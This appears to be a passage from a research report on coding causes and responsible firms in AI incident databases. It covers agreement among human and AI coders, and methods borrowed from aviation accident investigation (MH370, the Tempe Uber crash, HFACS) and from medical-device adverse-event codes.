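Human reviewers agreed least on severity. In the MIT pilot, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read reports of ten incidents and used the same instructions as the language models. Their weighted kappa, which penalises a rating of 2 against 3 less than a rating of 1 against 4, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. The severity figure is based on 100 ratings, because the reviewers rated ten kinds of harm per incident, but the risk figure is based on only ten. The pilot didn't test developer or deployer roles, and the closest thing it tested was the causal taxonomy of entity, intent and timing.

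The MIT kappa of 0.56 comes from ten ratings, so it is compatible with anything from poor to very good agreement. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of 17 security risks with a ranking based on incidents and reported a weighted kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. An estimate from ten ratings is unlikely to be much more precise.

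In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI models from different companies to label incidents involving AI agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash each labelled 252 incidents on six dimensions, including the root cause. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.65 to 0.88, depending on the dimension. They disagreed on at least one dimension in 134 incidents, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna broke the ties.

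Wang and colleagues then checked the root-cause labels in two ways. GPT-5.6-luna relabelled 72 incidents without seeing the existing labels and chose the same root cause in 55, or 76% (kappa 0.70). One of the researchers read 30 random incidents and agreed with the root cause in all 30. If the researcher's true rate of agreement had also been 76%, the chance of agreeing on all 30 would have been about 3 in 10,000.

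The researcher may be a better judge than the model, but was apparently checking existing labels, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to arrive at the same one independently. The blind check is therefore the better guide to reliability, but it may still overstate agreement slightly, because GPT-5.6-luna had helped decide some of the labels it was checking.

### Engineers with internal records

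Coders can agree much more closely when they have better evidence. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 serious incidents at Microsoft in which services that run AI models failed or slowed down. Five engineers labelled about 31 incidents each, assigning every incident to one of four causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) or operations. The team then relabelled 31 of the incidents, and kappa between the old and new labels was 0.89 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.00).

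With only 31 incidents, a single disagreement noticeably changes kappa. Given the study's mix of causes, two disagreements would produce a kappa of about 0.89, and three would produce about 0.83.

The engineers had runtime logs, dashboards and postmortem reports. They also had only four categories to choose from, compared with 11 root causes in the study by Wang and colleagues. They had refined their rules after a pilot, they knew the service well, and they never had to work out whose service had failed. Supporters of the third view could cite this study as evidence that access to company records solves the problem, but any of these other conditions could also have raised the agreement.

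One of the engineers' rules would have raised agreement between coders without making the labels more accurate. When an incident had several contributing causes, the engineers chose whichever appeared first in the incident summary. Two coders can apply that rule identically, but the order of causes may depend only on how the summary's writer chose to tell the story.

A fairer test of internal records would hold the categories and rules constant. Half the coders would receive only news reports of an incident, and the other half would also receive the company's logs. Any difference in agreement would then be due to the evidence.

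### AI coders measured against people

Researchers often judge an AI coder by comparing its labels with human labels, then revise its prompt until the match improves. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) reports a typical example. Two researchers labelled which work tasks involved AI in a set of incidents and reached a kappa of 0.89 with each other. A language model's kappa against their agreed labels was 0.76. After the researchers revised the prompt and reran the model on the same 100 incidents, its kappa rose to 0.97.

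The revision may well have helped, since it added a sensible requirement that both the task and the sector fit the incident. But 0.97 is an optimistic estimate for new incidents, because the researchers had already seen the model's errors on these incidents. They would need a fresh set to know how much of the improvement carries over.

The MIT pilot has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Four of the eight models initially scored below zero on the EU risk level. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the models' reasoning, focusing on ratings that differed from the human consensus, and proposed five clarifications to the prompt. With all five added, Opus matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy, but it was tested on the same ten incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository acknowledges the problem and plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

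The human baseline was also too low. The pilot measured each model against the two reviewers' agreed answers, but measured the reviewers only against each other. Suppose the reviewers had agreed on seven incidents out of ten and settled each of the other three by adopting one reviewer's answer. On average, each reviewer would match the agreed answers on 8.5 incidents. A model that matched them on seven would meet the baseline despite doing worse than the average reviewer. The repository's conclusion that the models have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline" is therefore too generous. The pilot should have compared both the models and the two reviewers with a third reviewer's answers.

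### Double coding without published figures

Two other projects had several people code the same incidents, but neither provides a usable figure for developers or deployers.

According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, two CSET annotators classified every incident independently before peer review. It gives no agreement figure, but an outside researcher could calculate one because the database keeps the annotators' work in separate sets, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. Each incident had two annotators but the sets are numbered up to at least three, so different pairs probably coded different incidents, which Krippendorff's alpha can handle. The researcher would need to check whether annotators changed their codes after peer review, since that would make the agreement look too high.

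In the most useful CSET field for this purpose, annotators answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the harm. Agreement on this field would show how reliably people judge that an AI system contributed at all, but not whether they can identify the firm behind it. Another field, "Characterizing Entities and the Harm", has no definition beyond its title, so the researcher would have to check the entries to see whether annotators had recorded firms' roles there.

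Abercrombie and colleagues had volunteers label entries from the AIAAIC Repository while developing their taxonomy of harms. Each week they looked for entries the volunteers had labeled differently and changed the definitions to increase consensus. This process is good for clarifying definitions, but it doesn't independently test the finished ones. Any figure from it would also measure agreement on types of harm, not on who built or used the system.

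### Why agreement is not accuracy

The rate at which two coders agree sets a maximum for their average accuracy, but doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. If they disagree on 10 incidents out of 100, at least one is wrong each time, so their average accuracy can't exceed 95%. It could be far lower, because they may both be wrong on any of the 90 incidents where they agree.

Coders can agree and still be wrong, most obviously because they share a source. Two careful coders will copy the same reporter's mistake and agree perfectly, and strict rules make this more likely. At the extreme, a rule requiring "unknown" in every record would produce 100% agreement and no information. Kappa would be undefined, because chance agreement would also be 100% and the formula would divide zero by zero.

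Coders can also agree on a label that doesn't identify the cause. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and a machine-learning engineer at Meta independently sorted 20 AI incidents into six classes and agreed on all 20, for a kappa of 1.00. With only 20 incidents, a true agreement rate as low as 83% is still plausible. In two of the incidents, a model hallucinated legal advice or citations, but both coders chose the class for legal liability, which was the consequence. A count of causes based on those labels would miss both hallucinations.

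Two AI models from one company may make the same mistakes, since they were probably trained on similar data and in similar ways. For example, both may have learned that lawyers who mention an "AI tool" usually mean ChatGPT. If both then ignore the rule against using general knowledge, they will both enter "OpenAI", and their agreement will count as evidence that the coding is reliable. Allmendinger and colleagues' quotation rule partly protects against this.

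Using models from different companies, as Wang and colleagues did, should help but may not be enough. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) compared an AI pipeline's labels for 60 messages with labels from two people and from another company's GPT models. The GPT models agreed fairly well with the pipeline (kappas of 0.68 to 0.71). The people agreed less, both with the pipeline (0.44 and 0.48) and with each other (0.47). The models may have applied the definitions more consistently than the people, or they may have shared tendencies that the people lacked. Kappa can't distinguish these explanations, and the study rightly treats neither group's labels as the truth.

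### A test on incidents whose model was later revealed

To measure accuracy, researchers need incidents whose correct answer eventually came out. A lawyer might at first blame an unnamed "AI tool" and then identify it at a hearing a month later. Coders could work from the early reports alone, and researchers could compare their entries with the name that emerged. The study could run as follows:

1. Find at least 100 incidents in which early reports omitted the developer and a court record, company statement or investigation later identified it. The AI Incident Database is a good place to look, because it attaches later reports to the original incident.
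2. For each incident, assemble only the material published before the identification.
3. Add incidents whose developer was never revealed, some whose early reports did name it, and some in which AI turned out not to be involved. Otherwise coders will learn that every file conceals a company they are supposed to guess.
4. Write and adjust the coding rules on a separate set of incidents.
5. Randomly assign coders to one of two rules. Under the first, they enter only what a source establishes. Under the second, they may infer a name but must mark it "known" or "potential". Each rule needs at least two people and models from two companies.
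6. Have every coder record the developer, deployer and upstream provider separately, with a status as well as a name, and an infrastructure provider where a source shows what its service did.

AI coders need an extra precaution because their training data may include the later identification, which would let them recall the answer instead of inferring it. Researchers should use only incidents resolved after the coder's training data ends, and should disconnect the coder from the web. Better still, they could have coders label new incidents now, store the answers, and score them as the facts emerge. This would take longer, and many incidents would never be resolved, but nobody could accidentally include a later article in the case file.

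For each role, the researchers should report kappa, how many times coders agreed on "unknown", and how many times they agreed on a name. They should also report how many names were right and how many were wrong, and how often a "potential" name proved correct.

Researchers measuring agreement should also count how often two coders give the same wrong name. If each coder is wrong on 20% of incidents and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4%, and they will give the same wrong name on even fewer. If they gave the same wrong name on 12%, they would clearly share a source of error, and a high kappa between them would be much weaker evidence that their coding is accurate.

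The margin of error on a percentage would be at most about 10 points with 100 resolved incidents and about 31 with ten. The researchers would need enough incidents of each kind to report court filings and scams separately, because court proceedings are far more likely than an anonymous phone call to reveal which tool was used. A good score on court filings would be weak evidence of a good score on voice-cloning scams.

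The study also needs a simple benchmark for coders who infer names. If 60 of the 100 revealed tools were ChatGPT, someone who wrote "OpenAI" every time would be right in 60% of cases without reading the evidence. If coders who read the evidence also scored only 60%, there would be no reason to publish their guesses in the database.

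## How aviation codes causes that are not established

Aviation authorities were coding the causes of accidents long before AI incident databases existed, so the editors of those databases could reasonably copy their methods. If the methods work because aviation has better rules for recording what is unknown, editors could adopt those rules immediately. But if they work mostly because investigators have better evidence, the rules would help editors who work from news stories much less.

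Aviation's rules work well when investigators know what happened but not why. They weren't designed for cases where the product is unknown, because investigators nearly always know which aircraft crashed, who built it and who was flying it.

### Keeping events, causes and blame apart

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that established the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), sets the international rules for accident investigations. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the sole objective of these investigations is to help prevent future accidents, and investigators don't apportion blame or liability. Courts still can, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires any such proceedings to be separate from the investigation.

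ICAO's *Annex 13* (2001) defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident. Later editions add "contributing factors", whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. This standard is easier to meet than the AIID's but-for test, under which something is a cause only if the harm probably would not have happened without it. It suits causes such as poor training, which may raise the risk of many accidents without being clearly necessary to any one of them. In an AI database, it would also count many more firms as contributors, since almost any supplier's choices could have slightly changed the odds of harm.

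According to ICAO, its accident reporting taxonomy, ADREP, also has separate code lists for events, for explanatory factors, and for organisations and persons. A coder can therefore code the events and leave the explanatory factors blank.

The best-known list is ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017). A joint team from ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of government officials and industry leaders, wrote it for accident databases worldwide. Most of its 36 categories describe what happened. A coder enters "runway excursion" whenever an aircraft leaves the runway, whether or not the pilot intended it and whatever the cause. One accident can have several categories, so if an engine fails and the pilot then loses control, the coder enters both. Jiao and colleagues' coders could give each incident only one failure mode, so they had to choose between causes when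 an incident had more than one.

The separation isn't complete, because "System/component failure" is partly an explanation. It covers both software errors and bad maintenance, so a coder can use it without deciding whether the manufacturer or the mechanics made the mistake. Researchers then can't tell from the code which it was.

Two of the categories are for events that fit nowhere else. Coders use "Other" when they know what happened but the list has no category for it, and "Unknown or undetermined" when they don't have enough information to choose one. The MIT causal taxonomy uses "Other" partly for missing information and would be clearer if it made the same distinction. But coders use ICAO's "Unknown or undetermined" both for missing aircraft and for accidents they expect to learn more about soon, so last week's crash can get the same code as a disappearance that investigators have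 given up on. Recording a date and whether the investigation is still open would distinguish them.

The document also records its own changes. Coders used to enter bird strikes as "other", and a note suggests that users update their old records now that birds have a category. Another note says that some medical emergencies counted as cabin events until October 2013, so a researcher who sees cabin events fall after that date can find out that the definition changed. The AIID could publish a similar list of the tags it has renamed or merged.

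An ICAO study group also reviews how states have categorised the previous year's accidents to aeroplanes of more than 5,700 kg, so states don't make the final decision on their own codes. According to ICAO, the group includes the American and European authorities as well as Boeing and Airbus. Manufacturers know their aircraft best, but they also have an interest in how accidents are classified. An AI database that asked developers to check its codes would face the same problem.

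### MH370: a full investigation without a cause

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 while flying from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. According to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Timeline of significant actions*, Malaysia released its fourth interim statement in March 2018, a second underwater search ended that May without finding the aircraft, and the final report came out at the end of July. Kok Soo Chon, who led the investigation, told reporters that his team could not determine the real cause and that only the wreckage could settle it (Euronews, 2018).

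The investigators' reasons are more useful to a coder than the bare conclusion because they show which explanations the team considered and what evidence would help to choose between them. In the passages that Malay Mail (2018) quoted, the investigators wrote that without wreckage or recorded flight data they could not identify a plausible aircraft failure that would explain the change of course and the loss of systems, or rule one out. They also could not exclude intervention by a third party.

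The team did establish part of the sequence. *New report says it's still unknown why Flight MH370 disappeared* (Masri, 2018) reports that Kok said the aircraft had turned back under manual control, not on autopilot, but could not say why. The manual turn fits hijacking, sabotage and suicide, which ICAO's security category covers, but it also fits a crew trying to get a damaged aircraft home. Coding the cause as "security related (potential)" would cast suspicion on a few identifiable people, using evidence that is just as consistent with their innocence. With separate lists, the coder can enter the turn as an event and leave its explanation undetermined.

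The MH370 investigators knew the airline, the manufacturer and the individual aircraft, a Boeing 777 registered as 9M-MRO, but not what had happened on board. The Sullivan & Cromwell bankruptcy case is almost the reverse, because the public knows roughly what went wrong but not which product was involved. ICAO's "undetermined" code describes an unknown cause. An AI database would need a similar code for the cause and for each role.

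The investigation is also good evidence that aviation investigators depend on flight recorders to establish causes. The team had four years, help from other governments and the usual international rules, but it could not find the cause because it had neither the recorders nor the main wreckage.

### Tempe: several contributors to one death

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates aviation accidents and some road crashes. For each accident, it determines a "probable cause" and can add contributing factors. One crash it investigated was in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated test car killed a pedestrian on 18 March 2018. According to the NTSB, the car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and that system was controlling the car when it hit her. A safety driver was in the driver's seat to take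 over if the system failed.

The table compares the findings in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) with the entries an editor could make under the AIID's current rules.

| Party or system | NTSB | AIID field |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Probable cause: she was looking at her phone and not monitoring the road or the system | Deployer, because she operated the system |
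| Uber | Contributing: poor risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers, and too little done about their overreliance on automation, all due to an inadequate safety culture | Developer and deployer |
| Pedestrian | Contributing: she crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired | Harmed party |
| Arizona's transport department | Contributing: insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing | None |
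| Driving system | Failure described in the report, but not in the probable cause | Implicated system |

The AIID's fields identify most of the parties but not what each did. Uber would have the same two labels even if its supervision had been excellent. Arizona's transport department would not appear in any role field, because it neither built nor used the system, though an editor could mention it in the description. The NTSB's findings therefore offer some evidence of how often weak regulation contributes to AI incidents, which the AIID's role fields do not.

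A database that copied only the NTSB's probable cause would record the crash as human error and leave it out of any count of perception failures. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* reported that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The probable cause does not mention this. Yet the death probably required both the driver's inattention and the system's failure, since either an attentive driver or a system that recognised the pedestrian might have stopped the car in time.

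The wording also ranks the contributors. The Board aims to prevent accidents, but a reader who sees the driver under "probable cause" and the company under "contributing" may well conclude that the driver was more to blame. Yet the company's choices may matter more for preventing the next death. Streetsblog USA reported that Uber had cut its test drivers from two per car to one five months earlier and had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. Uber could have reversed either decision for every car it was testing. An AI database would do better to follow ICAO's occurrence categories and list the causes without choosing a main one.

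The NTSB also sends its findings to people who can act on them. In December 2019 it sent the case to the head of the federal road-safety regulator and asked for a response to its recommendations within 90 days (NTSB, 2019). When the Board later found a mistake in the title of its report, it reissued the report and printed the date and nature of the correction on the title page. The mistake was trivial, but the note shows readers with an older copy what changed. An AIID editor could add the same kind of note when removing a wrongly named developer, where it would matter much more.

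### The four levels of HFACS

Once investigators have found the causes of an accident, analysts often want to compare them with the causes of others. The most studied method is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for aviation. It has four levels, from the operator's act up to the organisation. Tempe would supply an example for each:

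- **Unsafe acts:** the driver looked at her phone instead of the road.
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts:** she had come to rely too much on the automation.
- **Unsafe supervision:** Uber did not oversee its drivers effectively.
- **Organisational influences:** Uber had an inadequate safety culture.

*Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* explains that, in theory, correcting a condition at any level breaks the chain and prevents the accident. Analysts therefore look beyond the operator. But the original scheme's levels end at the organisation, so it has no category for Arizona's weak oversight.

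The four levels contain 19 categories. The "unsafe acts" level, for instance, has categories for errors of skill, decision and perception, and for routine and exceptional rule violations. Some organisations add a third layer of much finer codes. The version used by the US Department of Defense has had about 147 of these "nanocodes".

### Whether HFACS coders agree

Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested an Australian military version of HFACS under fairly realistic conditions. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) describes the design. Eleven air traffic control officers with varying experience of the scheme had to find and classify the causes in two randomly chosen incident reports. They agreed on 39.9% of categories and 19.8% of nanocodes. Four coders also recoded five reports four to 20 months after first coding them, and matched their earlier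 categories only 36% to 46% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore came from inconsistency within individual coders rather than differences between them.

Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, asked three human factors specialists and four air traffic controllers to code findings that the researcher had already identified in 14 incident reports. All seven trained themselves from a workbook. Agreement on categories was still only about 35% in both groups, so neither the difficulty of finding the causes nor a lack of specialist knowledge can fully explain the low scores.

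Ergai's own study had better results. She recruited 125 safety professionals who had just finished a two-day course and gave them 95 short statements from real accident reports, five for each category. In one, a forklift driver had underestimated a container's weight and the forklift tipped over. On average, two coders chose the same level for 84.8% of the statements and the same category for 68.7%. O'Connor had earlier tested the American military version on 123 students at a naval aviation safety school, who coded two accident scenarios (*A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense*).

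| Study | Material | Four levels | Categories | Nanocodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen and Shorrock | Two incident reports | Not given | 39.9% | 19.8% |
| Olsen, specialists | Findings from 14 reports | 56.4% | 34.5% | Not used |
| Olsen, controllers | Findings from 14 reports | 64.8% | 36.1% | Not used |
| O'Connor | Two accident scenarios | Not given | 53–99% | 24–43% |
| Ergai | 95 short statements | 84.8% | 68.7% | Not used |

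In every study that tested two layers, coders agreed less on the finer one. Some of that drop is due to chance, because coders who guess will match more often with four options than with 19. But in Ergai's study, Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance, also fell from 0.79 for levels to 0.67 for categories. When 59 of the coders repeated the task about two weeks later, the figures were almost the same (0.80 and 0.66).

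Agreement between coders did not fall steadily with distance from the event. Ergai's alphas were 0.82 for unsafe acts, 0.80 for preconditions, 0.73 for supervision and 0.80 for the organisation. The category with the lowest agreement, "decision error" (0.46), was at the level closest to the accident. It is hard to code because the coder has to know what the operator was thinking, which isn't necessary for "physical environment" (0.82). In the forklift case, 73% of the coders chose an error of perception, 20% an error of decision and 7% an error of skill, and the statement doesn't show which was right.

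These figures probably make remote causes look easier to code than they are. Ergai's coders received a sentence in which someone had already identified a failure, such as a supervisor's. In a real case, an investigator has to find that failure first, and two investigators may not look equally far up the organisation. Coding remote causes is even harder for AI incidents, because a news story about a chatbot's mistake seldom describes how the developer supervised its engineers.

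### A dispute over what the studies show

*Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 peer-reviewed papers and found that most reported acceptable reliability. Reliability was higher when coders had more training and when organisations had changed the original scheme less. Wiegmann and Shappell had created HFACS.

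Burnham (2017), a safety specialist at the US Air Force Safety Center, replied that the review had misread three of the papers. All three tested the military version of HFACS, and their good overall scores came largely from coders all rejecting codes that plainly didn't apply. By his count, five of the six papers that had examined agreement between coders found HFACS unreliable. The other eight had not set out to examine reliability.

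His objection to the overall scores is sound. Two coders who each pick five of 147 nanocodes, with none in common, disagree about every cause they picked. They are still scored as agreeing on 93% of the list, because both rejected the other 137 codes.

Shappell answered that nanocodes are not part of HFACS and that their failure shows little about the 19 categories. He is right about the three military papers, but his answer doesn't address Olsen's study, whose coders used only the ordinary categories and agreed about a third of the time. Training may explain much of the gap between that result and Ergai's, since her coders had two days of classroom training. The two studies also calculated agreement differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

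Working in teams doesn't seem to make the coding reliable. O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, divided 204 trainee safety officers into 30 simulated accident boards, and Burnham counts their study among those that found the military version unreliable. He also reported that the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 for this reason. The military kept the scheme, however, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) applies to the whole department.

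Later results are more favourable but still modest. Ergai's study was published in a journal as *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), with Shappell and Wiegmann among the co-authors. The abstract describes the scheme as reliable, whereas Ergai had written in her dissertation that it was a cause for considerable concern that not all 19 categories were reliable. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery* (Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues), three analysts coded observations from heart operations at two hospital systems and reached kappas of 0.635 and 0.642. These values only just count as "substantial" agreement, even though the analysts were trained and used the original scheme.

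### What AI databases can copy

Separate fields are the easiest part of aviation coding to adopt, because they need no new evidence. For the Sullivan & Cromwell motion, an editor could enter "false citations reached the court" as the event, and both "AI fabrication" and "failed citation review" as causes. The editor could mark the developer as "undetermined", give the date of the last search, and explain that the firm hasn't named the tool. Each entry could then be changed without changing the others.

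Annex 13 also requires a State to reopen a closed investigation if new and significant evidence appears. Editors of AI incident records can follow the same rule only if they notice the evidence, and they can't monitor every incident. Software could help by searching court dockets and news sites for new documents about incidents whose developer is undetermined, and alerting an editor when it finds one.

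The HFACS studies give reason to avoid adding too much detail. Australia's transport investigators follow the principle that a relatively simple scheme greatly improves data quality, according to the ATSB's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology*. They include a category only for events that people commonly report or that are rare but important. The people who run AI incident databases have more reason to be cautious, because their coders usually have only news stories to work from. They could start with a few broad causes and divide a cause only after independent coders had shown that they could tell its parts apart.

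Aviation's system for gathering evidence is much harder for AI incident databases to copy. Every airliner has a registration that investigators can trace to its operator and manufacturer, and it carries recorders built to survive a crash. The State where an accident happens must protect the evidence and keep custody of the aircraft. A false citation generated by an AI has no comparable mark to identify the model, and a database editor has no right to see the logs that could identify it.

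Tempe falls between the two. The car was a physical object on a public road, its operator was known from the start, and the NTSB had the authority to investigate. NTSB staff wrote a separate *Vehicle Automation Report* on the driving system alone. Even so, the Board took 20 months to adopt its findings on a single crash. In the voice-cloning case, there is no vehicle to examine and no known operator to question. An aviation-style record would have a complete entry for the event. The caller, the tool and any host would each be listed as "undetermined", with a note that nobody had found a recording or a log.

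## How medical-device reports code causes that are not established

Medical-device manufacturers often have to explain a failure with much less evidence than air accident investigators get. When a manufacturer investigates a complaint from a patient or hospital, the device may never come back for testing. Regulators therefore give manufacturers codes for cases where they found no cause, they could not examine the device, or the device seemed to work perfectly.

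The codes come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes part. According to the FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes*, each FDA code corresponds to a single IMDRF code. *Considerations for the selection of IMDRF Adverse Event Terminology* (IMDRF, 2026) explains how to choose codes and works through 20 examples.

### Seven annexes, seven questions

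The terminology has seven annexes, each covering a different aspect of the event. IMDRF expects every report to include at least one code from each annex.

| Annex | Question | Code when the answer is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A: device problem | What did people see go wrong? | Insufficient information (A26) |
| G: component | Which part was involved, or suspected? | Insufficient information (G07003) |
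| E: signs and symptoms | What condition did the patient develop? | Insufficient information (E2401) |
| F: health impact | What followed for the patient, such as surgery or death? | Insufficient information (F24) |
| B: type of investigation | How did the manufacturer investigate, or how will it? | Not yet determined (B21), not allowed in a final report |
| C: findings | What did the investigation find? | Results pending (C21), not allowed in a final report |
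| D: conclusion | What was the root cause? | Not yet available (D16), not allowed in a final report |

Annex A is meant to be factual, so a manufacturer can report that a device shut down without deciding why. Aviation's separate lists allow much the same thing. Unlike the AI Incident Database, Annexes B and C also show what the manufacturer examined and what it found before it reached a conclusion.

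IMDRF points out that without the codes in the last column, nobody could tell missing information from a field that the reporter overlooked. With them, a manufacturer can submit a correctly coded first report when it knows only the name of the device. This limits the scheme's use for AI incidents, where the product's name is often unknown. Other parts of a device report identify the product and its maker, and the seven annexes have no code for "product unknown".

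### One report from complaint to conclusion

IMDRF gives the example of an implanted device that had to be removed because its battery ran down too early. In the first report, the manufacturer codes the observed problem as "Premature Discharge of Battery" and the component as "Battery". If it hasn't examined the device yet, it can use the "not yet" codes for the investigation, findings and conclusion. The US FDA's *How to Code an MDR Adverse Event Report* tells manufacturers that use these codes to file a follow-up report with different codes once the investigation ends.

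The manufacturer then analyses the device and finds that an abnormal capacitor made it draw too much current. In the final report, the manufacturer codes the component as "Capacitor", the finding as "Electrical/Electronic Component Problem Identified" and the conclusion as "Cause Traced to Component Failure".

The observed problem stays the same, because IMDRF wants problem codes to describe what people saw at the time. If the form had only one field for what went wrong, the manufacturer would have entered "battery" and later replaced it with "capacitor". A researcher looking for devices that ran down early would then have missed the case.

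Manufacturers can still correct an observation. In another example, a hospital reports that a ventilator is "inoperative" and that its log shows an error. The manufacturer codes the log error and adds "Insufficient Device Problem Information" for the rest. When it learns that the ventilator kept restarting, it replaces the second code with "Failure to Power Up".

### When nobody finds the cause

IMDRF's examples include several unexplained failures, and the codes distinguish between them quite well if a reader looks at more than one annex.

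| Device and complaint | Evidence | Findings | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye lens that was unstable | Lens not returned. Production records and past complaints showed nothing | No Findings Available (C20) | Cause Not Established (D15) |
| Patient monitor with no audible alarm | Monitor tested and its log reviewed. No fault found | Device Problem Excluded (C1902) | Cause Not Established (D15) |
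| Glucose monitor that read too low | Monitor not returned. Its app's log confirmed the complaint | Malfunction Observed Without Conclusive Finding (C24) | Cause Linked to Device but Unable to Trace More Specifically (D1501) |

The lens and the patient monitor have the same conclusion code, D15, although the manufacturer never saw the lens and believes it has ruled out the monitor as the cause. The FDA's definition of the code, in CISMeF's *Cause Not Established*, covers both because it requires only that the findings lead to no clear conclusion. Anyone who counts D15 codes without checking the findings will therefore mix devices that nobody tested with devices that passed their tests.

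The findings code for the patient monitor is new. The IMDRF (2026) release notes list C1901 and C1902 as additions under the older code C19, "No Device Problem Found". A manufacturer uses C1902 when the findings clearly confirm that the device had no problem, according to CISMeF's *Device Problem Excluded*. CISMeF's *Unable to Exclude Device Problem* defines a matching FDA term, presumably C1901, for findings that confirm neither the presence nor the absence of a problem.

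People who code AI incidents could use the same distinction, but they could rarely choose the first option. A chatbot's answers can vary, so if its developer enters the same question again and gets a correct answer, that doesn't show that the original answer was correct. The developer would need the log of the original conversation.

For the lens and the glucose monitor, the manufacturer also uses a type-of-investigation code, "Device Not Returned" (B17). This code shows why the evidence is weak, and the manufacturer can still report any other checks it made. For AI incidents, "logs not supplied" and "version no longer available" would be more useful entries, because a hosted model, unlike a faulty pump, stays with its developer, who may have replaced it before anyone complains.

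### Likely causes coded as certain

The conclusion codes work less well when a manufacturer has a good guess about the cause. In one example, a fine catheter breaks during eye surgery, and the manufacturer decides that another surgical instrument is "the most likely cause". IMDRF codes this as "Cause Traced to Another Device". In another, a metal plate breaks in a patient's leg and the manufacturer states that it can't determine the root cause, but IMDRF codes this as "Cause Traced to Component Failure". Yet when a manufacturer can't determine why an implanted catheter fractured, IMDRF uses D1501, the code for a cause that nobody could trace further.

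A reader who sees only the code can't tell the guess about the surgical instrument from a proven cause. The "known" and "potential" labels that some coders of AI incidents use would fix this with little extra work.

Drug safety has a graded scale for the same purpose. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* argues that people who monitor medical AI can learn much from how regulators monitor drugs. On the World Health Organization's scale, an assessor can call the link between a drug and a reaction certain, probable, possible or unlikely. Two other categories are "conditional", used when more data are needed or already under review, and "unassessable", used when the information is insufficient or contradictory and nobody can supplement it. These two categories help reviewers tell which cases are worth revisiting and which will probably stay unresolved.

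On such a scale, the surgical instrument might count as a "probable" cause. The scale would be less helpful for the Sullivan & Cromwell motion, because it grades the link between a reaction and a suspected drug, and the motion has no suspected product. Any version for AI incidents would also need its own test of agreement between coders, since they may disagree on whether the same cause is "possible" or "probable".

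### The manufacturer judges its own product

Under the FDA's system, hospitals and importers code the observed problem, the component and the effects on the patient. Manufacturers code these too, and only they code the investigation, its findings and its conclusion. They therefore have a greater conflict of interest than manufacturers in aviation, who only sit on a group that reviews the codes.

Two of IMDRF's examples show how much discretion the codes leave. In the first, a patient with an artificial hip falls during intensive sport and the implant breaks. The instructions had warned against sport, so the conclusion is "Failure to Follow Instructions". In the second, a patient ignores a surgeon's advice and puts too much weight on a healing leg, and a plate breaks. The conclusion is "Reasonably Foreseeable Misuse", which implies that the manufacturer could have expected the behaviour. But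 it seems just as foreseeable that people with artificial hips will play sport, and a manufacturer that wanted to protect itself would prefer "Failure to Follow Instructions".

An AI incident database that accepted developers' findings should record who wrote each conclusion. Recording the type of investigation would also help, because readers can give less weight to a manufacturer's finding based only on production records than to one based on testing the device.

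### What the FDA's public database claims

The FDA publishes device reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, and anyone else may report voluntarily. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains that a report doesn't necessarily show that the device caused or contributed to the event. Under US regulations, a report isn't an admission by the company either.

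The FDA also warns that nobody can determine the cause of an event, or how common it is, from these reports alone. Many events go unreported, some reports contain errors, and the database doesn't show how often people use each device. The FDA therefore advises against using the reports to compare devices or to measure changes over time. Atherton and McGregor give users of the AI Incident Database a similar warning.

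The public version of a report leaves out much of the coding. The FDA's list of the fields that MAUDE displays includes the device problem and whether the manufacturer evaluated the device, but not the type of investigation, the findings or the conclusion. A reader who wants the manufacturer's view of the cause has to look for it in the written narrative, from which the FDA removes trade secrets.

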